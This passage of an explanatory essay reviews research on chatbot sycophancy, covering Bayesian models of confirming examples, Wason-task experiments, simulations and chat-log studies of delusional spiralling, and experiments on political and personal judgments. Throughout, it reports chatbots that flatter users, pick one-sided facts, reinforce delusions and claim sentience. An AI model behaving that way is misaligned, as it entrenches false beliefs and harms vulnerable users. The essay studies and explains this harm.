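Favero and colleagues also found that essays by MAIKE's users tended to improve more when the student more often followed a message about ideas with a substantial change to the text (a correlation of 0.49). Improvement was almost unrelated to the number of messages about ideas (0.05) or the number of substantial changes (0.08). Among users of the simpler chatbot, following messages about ideas with substantial changes had a slightly negative correlation with improvement (−0.14).

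This was one of thirteen measures the researchers tried, so the result may be a coincidence. Better writers may also be better at turning a discussion into a revision. But it makes sense that a good question does little if the person doesn't act on the answer. The shop owner might admit under questioning that a price cut could explain the rise in sales, and still spend the rest of the budget on branding.

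## How can confirming examples raise confidence without improving accuracy?

Suppose the geography tutor had asked about Arkansas instead of Washington and Oregon. Arkansas has plenty of water and grows rice, so the student would have had another true example of the theory that rice grows where there is a lot of water, and probably more confidence in it. A chatbot can have the same effect by choosing examples that fit what the user already thinks, even if it never praises the idea or says anything false.

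In February 2026, two researchers published a mathematical argument that confirming examples should mislead even someone who reasons from them perfectly, and an experiment with 557 people that tested it. The argument uses Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical account of how evidence should change a belief.

### How much should one example count?

In Bayesian updating, a person takes the probability they gave each hypothesis before seeing the evidence, multiplies it by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, and scales the results to add up to 100%. In symbols, *p*(*h* | *d*) is proportional to *p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*), where *h* is a hypothesis and *d* is the evidence. If the evidence is ten times as likely under one hypothesis as under another, the odds of the first against the second rise tenfold. Evidence that is equally likely under both leaves those odds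 unchanged.

Suppose someone has to guess a rule for triples of even numbers from 2 to 20. The rule "even numbers rising by 2" allows eight triples, from 2-4-6 to 16-18-20. The broader rule "any three even numbers" allows 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, since the numbers can come in any order and can repeat. The person then learns that 8-10-12 fits the rule. If that triple was a random pick from everything the rule allows, the chance of picking it was 1 in 8 under the narrow rule and 1 in 1,000 under the broad one. It therefore favours the narrow rule by 125 to 1, and a second random triple rising by 2 would raise this to more than 15,000 to 1.

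In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum calls this the size principle and finds that people's guesses follow it quite closely. Eight people saw examples from an unknown set of numbers and judged which other numbers belonged to it. After seeing only 16, they were unsure about most numbers. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they overwhelmingly accepted the powers of two and rejected everything else, although "even numbers" also fits those examples. This is sensible if the examples are random, because four random even numbers would hardly ever all be powers of two.

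Treating examples as random is a mistake if someone chose them to fit a guess. When the broad rule is true, a random triple will fit the narrow rule, "even numbers rising by 2," only 8 times in 1,000. But if a user guesses the narrow rule and the chatbot replies with an example of it, the triple will fit every time, whichever rule is true. The triple is then no evidence about which rule is right, but a user who takes it for a random pick will still count it as 125-to-1 evidence for the guess.

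### Why users don't get closer to the truth on average

Suppose 1,000 users have all seen 2-4-6. Each thinks there is an 80% chance that the rule is the narrow one, "rising by 2", and a 20% chance that it is the broad one, "any even numbers", which is the true rule. If they voice guesses in proportion to their beliefs, 800 will guess the narrow rule and 200 the broad one. The chatbot then gives each user a random example that fits their guess.

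The 800 who guessed the narrow rule see a triple that fits it and become 99.8% sure. Of the 200 who guessed the broad rule, about 198 see a triple that doesn't rise by 2 and become certain of the broad rule. The other one or two see one that does, and switch to the narrow rule. Nearly everyone is now almost certain, but the average belief in the true rule is still exactly 20%.

If the chatbot had drawn its examples from the true rule instead, about 992 of the 1,000 users would have seen a triple that ruled out the narrow one.

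The same result holds for any set of hypotheses:

1. Everyone sees the same first example, *a*, and gives each hypothesis *h* the probability *p*(*h* | *a*). Each user then voices a guess, *g*. This step assumes that the share of users who voice a guess equals the probability they give it.
2. The chatbot picks a new example, *d*, with probability *p*(*d* | *g*). Adding up over all the guesses, the share of users who see *d* is *p*(*d* | *a*), which is how often they would have expected to see it. This assumes that the chatbot's choice depends on the guess and not on the truth.
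3. Each user's belief in *h* becomes *p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *a*) / *p*(*d* | *a*). This assumes that the user treats *d* as a new, independent example of the true rule.
4. To average over users, multiply this by the share who saw *d* and add up over every possible *d*. The two *p*(*d* | *a*) terms cancel, which leaves *p*(*h* | *a*) multiplied by the sum of *p*(*d* | *h*). That sum is 1, so the average belief in *h* is still *p*(*h* | *a*). This step is only arithmetic and needs no further assumption.

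The true rule doesn't appear in the calculation, so users can't learn about it. But as each user receives more examples that fit their own guess, they become more confident in it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models longer conversations, in which the user voices an opinion in every round.

The conclusion does not depend heavily on the assumption about guesses. If all 1,000 users voiced the hypothesis they thought most likely, they would all say "rising by 2", and the average belief in the true rule would fall from 20% to 0.2%. The average would improve only if the most popular guess were correct.

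The third step is easier to dispute, because users might realise that the chatbot chose its example to suit them. Navarro, Dry and Lee distinguish two extreme assumptions a learner can make in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*. Under "strong sampling", the examples come from the true rule, so the size principle applies in full. Under "weak sampling", an example can rule out hypotheses it contradicts, but it doesn't favour any of those that remain. In two experiments, most people's judgments fitted a mixture of these assumptions that varied a lot from person to person. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when they were told that strong sampling applied, but still not consistently.

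In the number example, a user who thinks there is an even chance that the chatbot picked 8-10-12 just to fit the guess should favour the narrow rule by only about 2 to 1, instead of 125 to 1. Real users may also discount what a chatbot says when they recognise that it is flattering them, but an example looks much less like flattery than a compliment does.

Users would also have to notice when examples aren't independent. Navarro and colleagues imagine someone learning how strong beer is by drinking two glasses of the same Australian lager and then two other Australian beers. All four are about 4.5% alcohol, but the second glass of the same lager adds no information, and none of the four would lead the drinker to expect a Belgian beer at 8.5%. Similarly, several examples from a chatbot working from one guess are weaker evidence than the same number of independent examples.

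### Testing a guess with cases that fit it

The number game comes from the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 paper, *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students that 2-4-6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They proposed other triples, learned whether each one fitted, and announced what they thought the rule was when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

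Only six students got the rule right on their first announcement. They had tried 8 triples on average, while those whose first announcement was wrong had tried 3.7. The successful students also tried far more triples that conflicted with their earlier ideas, such as 6-4-2 after a series of rising numbers. Most of the others eventually found the rule, and *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which gives the same task to language models, puts the final total at 21 of the 29.

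One 19-year-old tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, and announced that each number was two more than the one before. Told that this was wrong, she next proposed that the middle number was the average of the other two, and then that the gaps between neighbouring numbers were equal. These are nearly the same rule. Wason thought that some students believed they had changed their rule when they had only reworded it. A chatbot that keeps rewording an idea might create the same impression of progress, though nobody in this experiment had their ideas restated by someone else.

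Psychologists often cite Wason's task as evidence of confirmation bias, a tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, offer a milder interpretation. They describe a "positive test strategy", in which people test a hypothesis on cases where they expect it to hold. Someone who guesses "rising by 2" will try 6-8-10. That person may sincerely want to know whether the guess is wrong, and in many situations such a test would be a good way to find out.

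Testing only examples that fit the guess fails in Wason's task because the guess is narrower than the true rule. Every triple that rises by 2 is also in increasing order, so the answer is always yes. Klayman and Ha give the example of a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to sell a product, when any visual advertising would work. More commercials will keep succeeding, and the manufacturer will never discover that magazine advertisements would have worked too. If only prime-time commercials worked, the guess would be too broad, and trying more television commercials would be the only way to reveal the mistake.

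Positive tests are also efficient when the thing to be explained is rare. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a doctor's theory picks out 10 people as likely to have it, of whom 5 do. Examining one of those 10 will reveal a mistake half the time, but examining one of the other 990 will reveal one only about once in 200 attempts. Austerweil and Griffiths (2011) prove in *Seeking Confirmation Is Rational for Deterministic Hypotheses* that testing what a theory predicts is the best strategy when each hypothesis makes a single definite prediction about the next event.

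These defences of the strategy depend on the test being able to fail, as it would if the doctor's patient could turn out to be healthy. A chatbot that supplies only cases where the guess holds removes that possibility, so the user sees what looks like a series of successful tests, though none of them could have failed.

To check the theory about the new logo, the shop owner from the earlier examples might ask a chatbot for other shops whose sales rose after a redesign. Suppose sales rise in 40% of shops in a typical quarter, and logos have no effect. Among 1,000 shops that changed their logo, about 400 would still see sales rise, and a chatbot could accurately cite several of them. To learn whether the new logo helped, the owner would need to know how many of the 1,000 succeeded and whether shops that kept their old logos did worse.

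### Five chatbots and one rule

An experiment by the same researchers tested the mathematical argument with a modified version of Wason's task. The rule was "all three numbers must be even", and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the triples instead of the participants. Everyone began with 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct, then did the same after each of two more triples.

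The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the chatbot:

- The confirming version chose triples that fitted both the participant's guess and the true rule, such as 8-10-12 for "increases by 2".
- The disconfirming version chose triples that broke the guess but fitted the true rule, such as 2-8-14.
- The random version took its triples from a fixed list of random even numbers, whatever the participant had guessed.
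- The default version had instructions to run the game, but none about how to choose triples.
- The agreeable version had instructions to validate the participant's thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but also none about choosing triples.

| Version | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
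| Agreeable | 11.8% | Between −56.8 and +9.5 |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The clearest difference was between the random and default versions. People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as the default group, and their confidence fell sharply. Seven in ten of them still failed, but many had probably realised that their first idea was wrong. The default group became slightly more confident, although only about one in 17 of them found the rule.

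The effect of confirming examples on confidence was also clear. Even among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming version and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one. The evidence that confirming examples made people less likely to find the rule is weaker. The difference between these two versions in how often people found it was 5.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The default version did 8.2 points worse than the disconfirming one, but this difference only just passed a one-sided statistical test.

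Disconfirming examples may have helped less than random ones because they didn't rule out similar guesses. Someone who has guessed "increases by 2" and then sees 2-8-14 can switch to "even numbers rising by equal steps", or just "rising even numbers". A random triple is likely to rule out all of these. Only 12% of the possible triples of even numbers up to 20 are in rising order, so most people who see a random triple will see one like 14-4-10 and have to give up the idea that order matters. This is an interpretation, since the experiment didn't test why random triples worked better. If it is right, a chatbot that argues against exactly what a user has said may leave the user with a slightly different version of the same mistake.

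Users of the agreeable version had a discovery rate of 11.8%, about the same as those who saw disconfirming triples and twice that of those with the default version, though differences between such low rates may be due to chance. The result suggests that a chatbot's warmth affects accuracy less than the examples people see. Making a chatbot less effusive therefore might not stop it from entrenching a wrong guess.

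The researchers conclude that an ordinary chatbot chooses examples much as one instructed to confirm the user's guess does. They infer this because the two groups of participants performed similarly. But their test of whether the discovery rates were equivalent allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points in either direction, twice the ordinary chatbot's discovery rate. The two versions' fairly similar effects on confidence are better support for the conclusion. The researchers suggest several possible reasons for this behavior, including that the model treats a stated guess as a request for supporting examples, or that it learned in training that people prefer agreement.

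More participants dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. People who were confused or discouraged by the random triples may have been more likely to leave, which would inflate that group's discovery rate. But this probably doesn't explain the main result. Even if a fifth of the random group had left without an answer and all of them would have failed, the discovery rate would still have been about 24%.

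It is less certain how far the result extends beyond number puzzles. The median participant spent 5.4 minutes on a task that had nothing at stake and involved a subject few people feel strongly about. The researchers think the effect could be weaker for political or personal beliefs because these are harder to change, or stronger because developers train models to avoid giving offence on such subjects.

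Random examples are also harder to get outside a puzzle. The experimenters knew the rule and could list triples that fitted it, but nobody has a list of correct facts about logos. The shop owner's nearest equivalent would be a group of shops that someone had picked before knowing how their sales turned out. A chatbot with access to those shops' sales records could report on all of them, including those where sales fell after a logo change.

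## How do long conversations lead some users to firm false beliefs?

The number puzzle lasted only three rounds, and the confirming chatbot raised people's confidence by about 10 points. Some real conversations run to thousands of messages, and a few users end up certain of plainly false claims, such as that they have founded a new branch of mathematics or that the chatbot is conscious. Journalists call this "AI psychosis", and researchers often call it delusional spiralling.

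In a long conversation, each reply can change what the user says next, which then changes the following reply. This could turn a slight suspicion into a firm belief even if no single reply is very persuasive.

### A chatbot that picks the more pleasing fact

Kartik Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model of this loop in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, published in February 2026. Their example is a user who wonders whether vaccines are safe, but the model fits any yes-or-no question. Suppose the shop owner is asking whether the new logo raised sales, and in fact it did nothing. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

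1. The owner voices an opinion, in proportion to belief. An owner who is 70% sure that the logo worked will say so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot finds two relevant facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth ("nearby shops had the same rise") and a 2/5 chance of pointing the wrong way ("three customers praised the new sign").
3. The chatbot reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a pleasing one picks whichever better supports the opinion the owner has just voiced.
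4. The owner updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot picked at random.

In this version, the chatbot pleases the owner without ever lying. It has no information about whether the logo worked and no goal of convincing the owner of anything.

Each fact favours the logo with probability 3/5 if the logo worked and 2/5 if it didn't, so a favourable fact multiplies the owner's odds that it worked by 1.5, and an unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. An undecided owner who hears twelve more favourable facts than unfavourable ones will reach odds of 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, and be more than 99% sure that the logo worked.

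An impartial chatbot reports a wrong-pointing fact 40% of the time. If the owner has just said that the logo worked, the pleasing chatbot reports a wrong-pointing fact unless both facts point the right way. Both point the right way 36% of the time (3/5 × 3/5), so the owner hears a wrong-pointing fact the other 64% of the time. If the owner has just said that the logo did nothing, the pleasing chatbot reports a wrong-pointing fact only when both facts point the wrong way, which happens 16% of the time (2/5 × 2/5).

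How often the owner is misled therefore depends on what the owner already believes.

| Owner's confidence that the logo worked | Wrong-pointing facts from an impartial chatbot | Wrong-pointing facts from a pleasing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 71% | 40% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% | 59% |
| 99% | 40% | 64% |

When the owner starts out undecided, the two chatbots are equally informative on average. Once the owner is more than about 71% confident in the mistake, the pleasing chatbot's next fact is more likely to strengthen it than to weaken it. An undecided owner reaches that level after hearing three more facts that point the wrong way than the right way. With an impartial chatbot, the next fact is always more likely to weaken the mistake, however confident the owner is.

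If the conversation is modeled as a random walk with these probabilities, about 15% of undecided owners who used the pleasing chatbot would become 99% sure of the false view within 100 rounds, compared with less than 1% of those who used an impartial one. Most of the others would become sure of the truth, and sooner than with an impartial chatbot, because the pleasing one tells them what they want to hear too. The average user may end up better informed while a minority becomes firmly deluded, so a study that reported only average accuracy could miss the harm.

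### Would truthfulness or a warning prevent it?

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven levels of sycophancy, from a chatbot that never tries to please the user to one that tries in every round. They counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the false view.

The first chatbot tested could also invent facts. Even when it tried to please the user in only one round in ten, significantly more users reached that level of certainty than with an impartial chatbot. When it did so in every round, half of them did. Its replies then contained no information about the truth, so users were as likely to become certain of one answer as the other. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also led some users to false certainty, but always fewer than the chatbot that tried to please. Since both chatbots said false things,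 this comparison isolates the effect of the feedback loop in which replies depend on the user's opinion.

Judging by the 15% figure, restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate but did not eliminate the effect. The researchers then tried warning the user. The warned user knows exactly how a chatbot chooses replies meant to please, but not how often it chooses them that way, and has to work out both that frequency and the answer during the conversation.

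Warnings lowered the rate a great deal. But if a chatbot could invent facts and gave sycophantic answers in 10% to 50% of rounds, forewarned users were still significantly more at risk than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the risk fell because the chatbot agreed so consistently that users noticed and stopped learning from it. Their confidence ended up near 50%, reflecting how little they had been told. A moderately sycophantic chatbot was more dangerous because it was informative often enough to seem worth listening to.

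When the researchers combined the two remedies, forewarned users were, oddly, more vulnerable to the chatbot that told only the truth than to the one that made things up. They suggest that selected truths leave fewer statistical traces than inventions do, so users find the selection harder to detect. Truthfulness still clearly helped users who had received no warning.

The researchers' claim that their ideal reasoner is an upper limit on how well real people could resist holds only within the model, where the user has no other source of information. The real shop owner can look at last year's accounts, ask an accountant or wait for next month's sales. The model also covers only a single yes-or-no question and starts with a user who has no opinion. Someone who began 90% sure of the truth would need to see 17 more facts supporting the false view than the true one to become 99% sure of the false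 view, and the pleasing chatbot would mostly give that person facts supporting the truth.

Other omissions probably make the model understate the risk. Its simulated users voice doubts as often as they feel them, whereas real users may mention only the view they favour. Its chatbot only reports facts, and never praises the user, develops the idea or refers back to what it said earlier. The researchers chose the probabilities arbitrarily, so the 15% shouldn't be read as a forecast. They report that other settings changed the rates but not the pattern.

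### What the chat logs contain

The closest study of real cases is Moore and colleagues' analysis of 19 users' chat logs. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. About half of the participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. One participant had been writing a screenplay with the chatbot and became attached to a character it was playing. One of the 19 died by suicide.

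"Reflective summaries," which were close to pure restatement, appeared in 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. In these summaries, the chatbot restated what the user had said to show understanding, often by condensing or paraphrasing it. The definition excludes summaries the user asked for and anything that adds new content or goes well beyond the original.

The researchers had no category for extension, so there is no matching figure for it. The nearest category is "grand significance" (37.5% of chatbot messages), which covers claims that the user or the ideas in the chat have historical, cosmic or spiritual importance. One chatbot told a user that a suggestion was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". A chatbot can develop an idea at length without making any such claim, so this figure is a poor measure of how common extension was.

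Both percentages are uncertain. A language model labelled the messages, and when people checked a small sample, they confirmed only 3 of the 9 it had labelled as reflective summaries and 4 of the 13 it had labelled as claims of grand significance. The labels for "positive affirmation", which covers explicit praise, endorsement and emotional reassurance, were much more accurate, with 15 of 18 confirmed. The model applied that label to 65% of the chatbots' messages. This is the best supported of the three figures, and it suggests that validation was more common than restatement.

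None of this shows that summaries or praise caused the delusions. All 19 users had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. They also didn't compare these users with people who used chatbots just as heavily and came to no harm. Those people may have received just as many summaries and compliments. Most of the messages whose model could be identified came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so newer chatbots may behave differently.

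In the logs, after a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to send and receive them.

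For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had experienced such a spiral. Many had started with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role-play or intensive work on an ambitious theory. The chatbot praised the work while helping to produce it, and some users came to treat the chatbot as an "intellectual authority". Some then contacted outsiders or pursued patents. Such a user appears to have two reasons to believe the theory, their own reasoning and an expert's approval, but the approval largely depends on the user's reasoning.

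### Who influences whom?

Perhaps these users would have become deluded anyway, and the chatbot only echoed them. People have long built delusions around radio and television, even though neither could agree with them. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for evidence on this question in the same 19 people's logs. They used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion, and found that 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' did. They then estimated how much each such message raised the odds that later messages would also endorse a delusion, and how quickly that influence faded.

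A model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs far better than one in which chatbots had no influence on users. A delusional message from the user sharply raised the odds that the chatbot would endorse a delusion in its reply, but half of this influence disappeared in less than half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and it was the stronger of the two after about two turns.

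The longest-lasting influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This influence took about two and a half turns to fall by half, and it could build up over successive delusional messages. For about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, it multiplied the odds of endorsing a delusion by an estimated factor of more than seven. Users' own earlier messages had that much influence on only 2.8% of users' messages.

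This fits how chatbots work. A language model produces each reply from the text of the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, and it is usually likely to continue in the same vein. If a chatbot has told the shop owner three times that the logo was a triumph, its fourth reply will probably assume so too, even if the owner has begun to sound doubtful. The model by Chandra and colleagues doesn't include this effect, so its chatbot would change its position as soon as the owner did.

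However, Mehta and colleagues couldn't vary the chatbots' behaviour, because deliberately encouraging delusions would be unethical. They relied on timing instead, which can mislead because a conversation that stays on one subject for an hour will contain runs of similar messages from both sides, whether or not either is persuading the other. The labels also describe what people wrote, not how firmly they believed it. The results make it less plausible that the chatbots were only echoing their users, but they don't establish how much of anyone's delusion a chatbot caused.

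### How chatbots change over twenty turns

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), a team based at Princeton University, avoided the ethical problem by replacing the user with another language model. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5. The simulated user was trusting and curious, and had instructions to follow the chatbot into delusional thinking but not to lead it there. The 14 opening messages included conspiracy theories, signs of mania and half-formed scientific ideas.

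The researchers tested each model through the ChatGPT website, as ordinary people use it, and through the API, which lets programs send messages directly to a model and is used in most automated tests. Two research assistants marked every instance of eight behaviours in each reply and rated its strength from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per turn for four of these behaviours.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, website | GPT-4o, API | GPT-5, website | GPT-5, API |
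|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing a delusion | 3.57 | 6.59 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Escalating the story or the emotion | 1.73 | 3.01 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Sycophancy or praise | 1.66 | 1.98 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Pushing back | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

On the website, GPT-5 reinforced delusions less than a third as much as GPT-4o did, but still praised the user about half as much. Reducing the most dangerous behaviour evidently didn't require eliminating the flattery. The researchers say that GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. This slightly overstates the frequency, because the score of 0.78 counts a strong instance up to three times.

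The two models looked much the same for the first few turns. On the website, their rates of reinforcement and escalation separated clearly only in the second half of the conversation. GPT-4o suggested getting help most often around the fourth turn and less and less after that, while GPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation went on. One assistant noted that GPT-4o had recommended professional help early in a conversation about mania, then "suddenly after around turn 7" began to escalate. A test that stopped after three or four turns would have missed these changes.

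Each column of the audit's table rests on only 14 conversations, and the assistants often disagreed about what counted as sycophancy. Because the users were simulated and told to be suggestible, the audit can show how a chatbot treats such a person but not whether a real person would be convinced. The results may also become outdated quickly. Another project's API tests of GPT-5 in August 2025 found about ten times as much bad behaviour as good, while the audit's own tests in October found more good than bad, although the model's name was the same.

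### Does a longer history make a chatbot more agreeable?

In the audit, the conversation got longer and stranger at the same time, so it is hard to say which change affected the chatbots' behaviour. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the two by giving models a long history and then asking about something unrelated. Over two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, about 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from an online forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person had done anything wrong.

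Each model answered under four conditions: with no history, with a student's real conversations, with a short profile of the student based on those conversations, and with unrelated conversations of the same length. The table gives the share of sycophantic replies with no history, and the change in percentage points with the student's conversations and with the profile.

| Model | No history | Change with real conversations | Change with a profile |
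|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Length by itself had some effect, since conversations that contained nothing about the student raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. But for three of the models, a short profile raised it far more than the long record the profile came from. This may be partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which a model could treat as a request to side with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that a one-paragraph profile made models agree more when they shouldn't. GPT 5.1's results show that the increase isn't inevitable.

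Many chatbots now keep such notes between conversations. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the notes contain a user's mistake. The researchers generated short conversations in which a simulated user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or morals, and later asked a model the relevant question. The model had either the full conversation or notes on it from one of three commercial memory systems. The researchers counted how often a model that had originally answered correctly switched to the user's wrong answer.

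With the full conversation, GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7% of the moral questions. With notes instead, it switched on 18.1%, 34.3% or 41.2%, depending on the memory system. The increase was much smaller on science and medicine, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%, perhaps because the model had firmer knowledge of those subjects. On the moral questions, it may also have treated a note about the user's views as a preference to respect, which would be a less troubling error than failing to recall facts.

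The researchers trace much of the problem to the systems' notes, which tend to record the user's claims but omit the chatbot's objections. With the system that produced the highest rate, the rate was nearly the same whether the chatbot had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). It fell to 6.9% when the user had accepted the criticism, because the correction was then something the user had said. When the notes recorded correct beliefs, most of the models' wrong answers to moral questions became right.

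A memory of this kind adds a step that the model by Chandra and colleagues doesn't have. In that model, the shop owner has to voice an opinion in every round, and the chatbot responds only to the latest one. With memory, the owner could say once that the new logo raised sales, hear from the chatbot that a price cut might explain the increase, and change the subject. If the system saved only the owner's claim, then when the owner asked a month later how to divide next year's budget, the chatbot would work from the claim that the logo raised sales and have no record of the price cut.

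## Do agreeable chatbots make people's judgments worse?

The users in the chat logs had all come to harm, so their cases can't show what agreeable chatbots do to people in general. Several teams have tested this by randomly assigning volunteers to chatbots with different instructions. Some found that agreeable chatbots left people with more extreme opinions, or more certain that they had been right in a quarrel. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that a chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, even though it measurably favoured each user's side.

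These findings conflict less than they seem to. Most of the harmful effects appeared in studies that compared a chatbot instructed to agree with people with one instructed to disagree. Chatbots without such instructions also agree too much, but they usually mention some opposing points, which seem to affect people's decisions more than the flattery does.

### Agreement and disagreement about politics

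Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with a total of 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their view, a second with a chatbot instructed to question it, and a third with GPT-4o without any added instructions. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. Before and after the conversation, people rated how much they supported gun control and how certain they were.

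*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeing chatbot made opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme than in the control group and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeing chatbot made opinions 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without instructions didn't reliably make opinions more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to.

These effects are small, and comparing the two chatbots without a control group would have made agreement look almost twice as harmful as it was. People who talked to the agreeing chatbot ended up about 5 points more extreme than those who talked to the disagreeing one, but nearly half of that difference arose because the disagreeing chatbot made opinions milder.

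Rathje and colleagues state in the abstract of their preprint's first version (September 2025) that disagreeable chatbots made people's views less extreme and less certain. This may not hold for everyone. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that tried to persuade them from a particular political standpoint. The researchers read the conversations and concluded that people with moderate views seemed easier to convince, while those with more extreme views might become entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. They present this as an exploratory finding for others to test.

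The second experiment by Rathje and colleagues used GPT-5 and three other issues: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third tested which part of sycophancy was responsible. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* that some of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots gave facts about the issue, while others only validated or disagreed. People who heard agreement ended up more extreme than people who heard disagreement only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation affected how much people enjoyed the conversation, but the one-sided choice of facts had the main effect on their opinions.

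### Approval and disapproval in personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied quarrels in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March. They first measured how often 11 language models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. The models approved 49% more often than people did. They also approved in 51% of a set of cases from an online forum where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

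Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such approval. In two, people imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with an approving or disapproving chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower people rated themselves on seven-point scales after approval than after disapproval.

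| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, in a live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Among those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

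In the imagined conflicts, approval made people's judgment worse by the forum's standard, since they became more convinced of a position that most outsiders rejected. The live conversations are harder to assess because nobody heard the other side. Some participants had probably behaved well, and a chatbot that told them otherwise would have pushed them towards an apology they didn't owe. The live experiment shows that a chatbot's verdict can change how people see a real quarrel, but not which verdicts were correct.

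Changing the chatbot's tone didn't help. People who read approval in a flat, machine-like style became as convinced that they were right as those who read it in a warm, informal style. Telling people that a reply came from an AI didn't help either. They trusted it less than a reply they thought a person had written, but it influenced them just as much.

The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This omission resembles the one-sided facts in the political experiments and may partly explain why tone mattered so little. It also fits the number puzzle result in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), where a chatbot's choice of examples affected people more than its warmth.

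Cheng and colleagues had no group that received a neutral reply or no reply, so the figures in the table combine the effect of approval with that of disapproval. They explain that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. Someone who describes a quarrel and gets no objection from the chatbot may reasonably conclude that there was nothing to object to.

### Agreement compared with neutrality

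An overlapping team made the missing comparison, with a neutral chatbot, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o wrote the neutral chatbot's replies, and a second request to the model removed any remaining validating or affirming language. In a study of 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. The researchers didn't report whether people felt more in the right, so this doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, but it suggests that disapproval accounts for a good part of that result.

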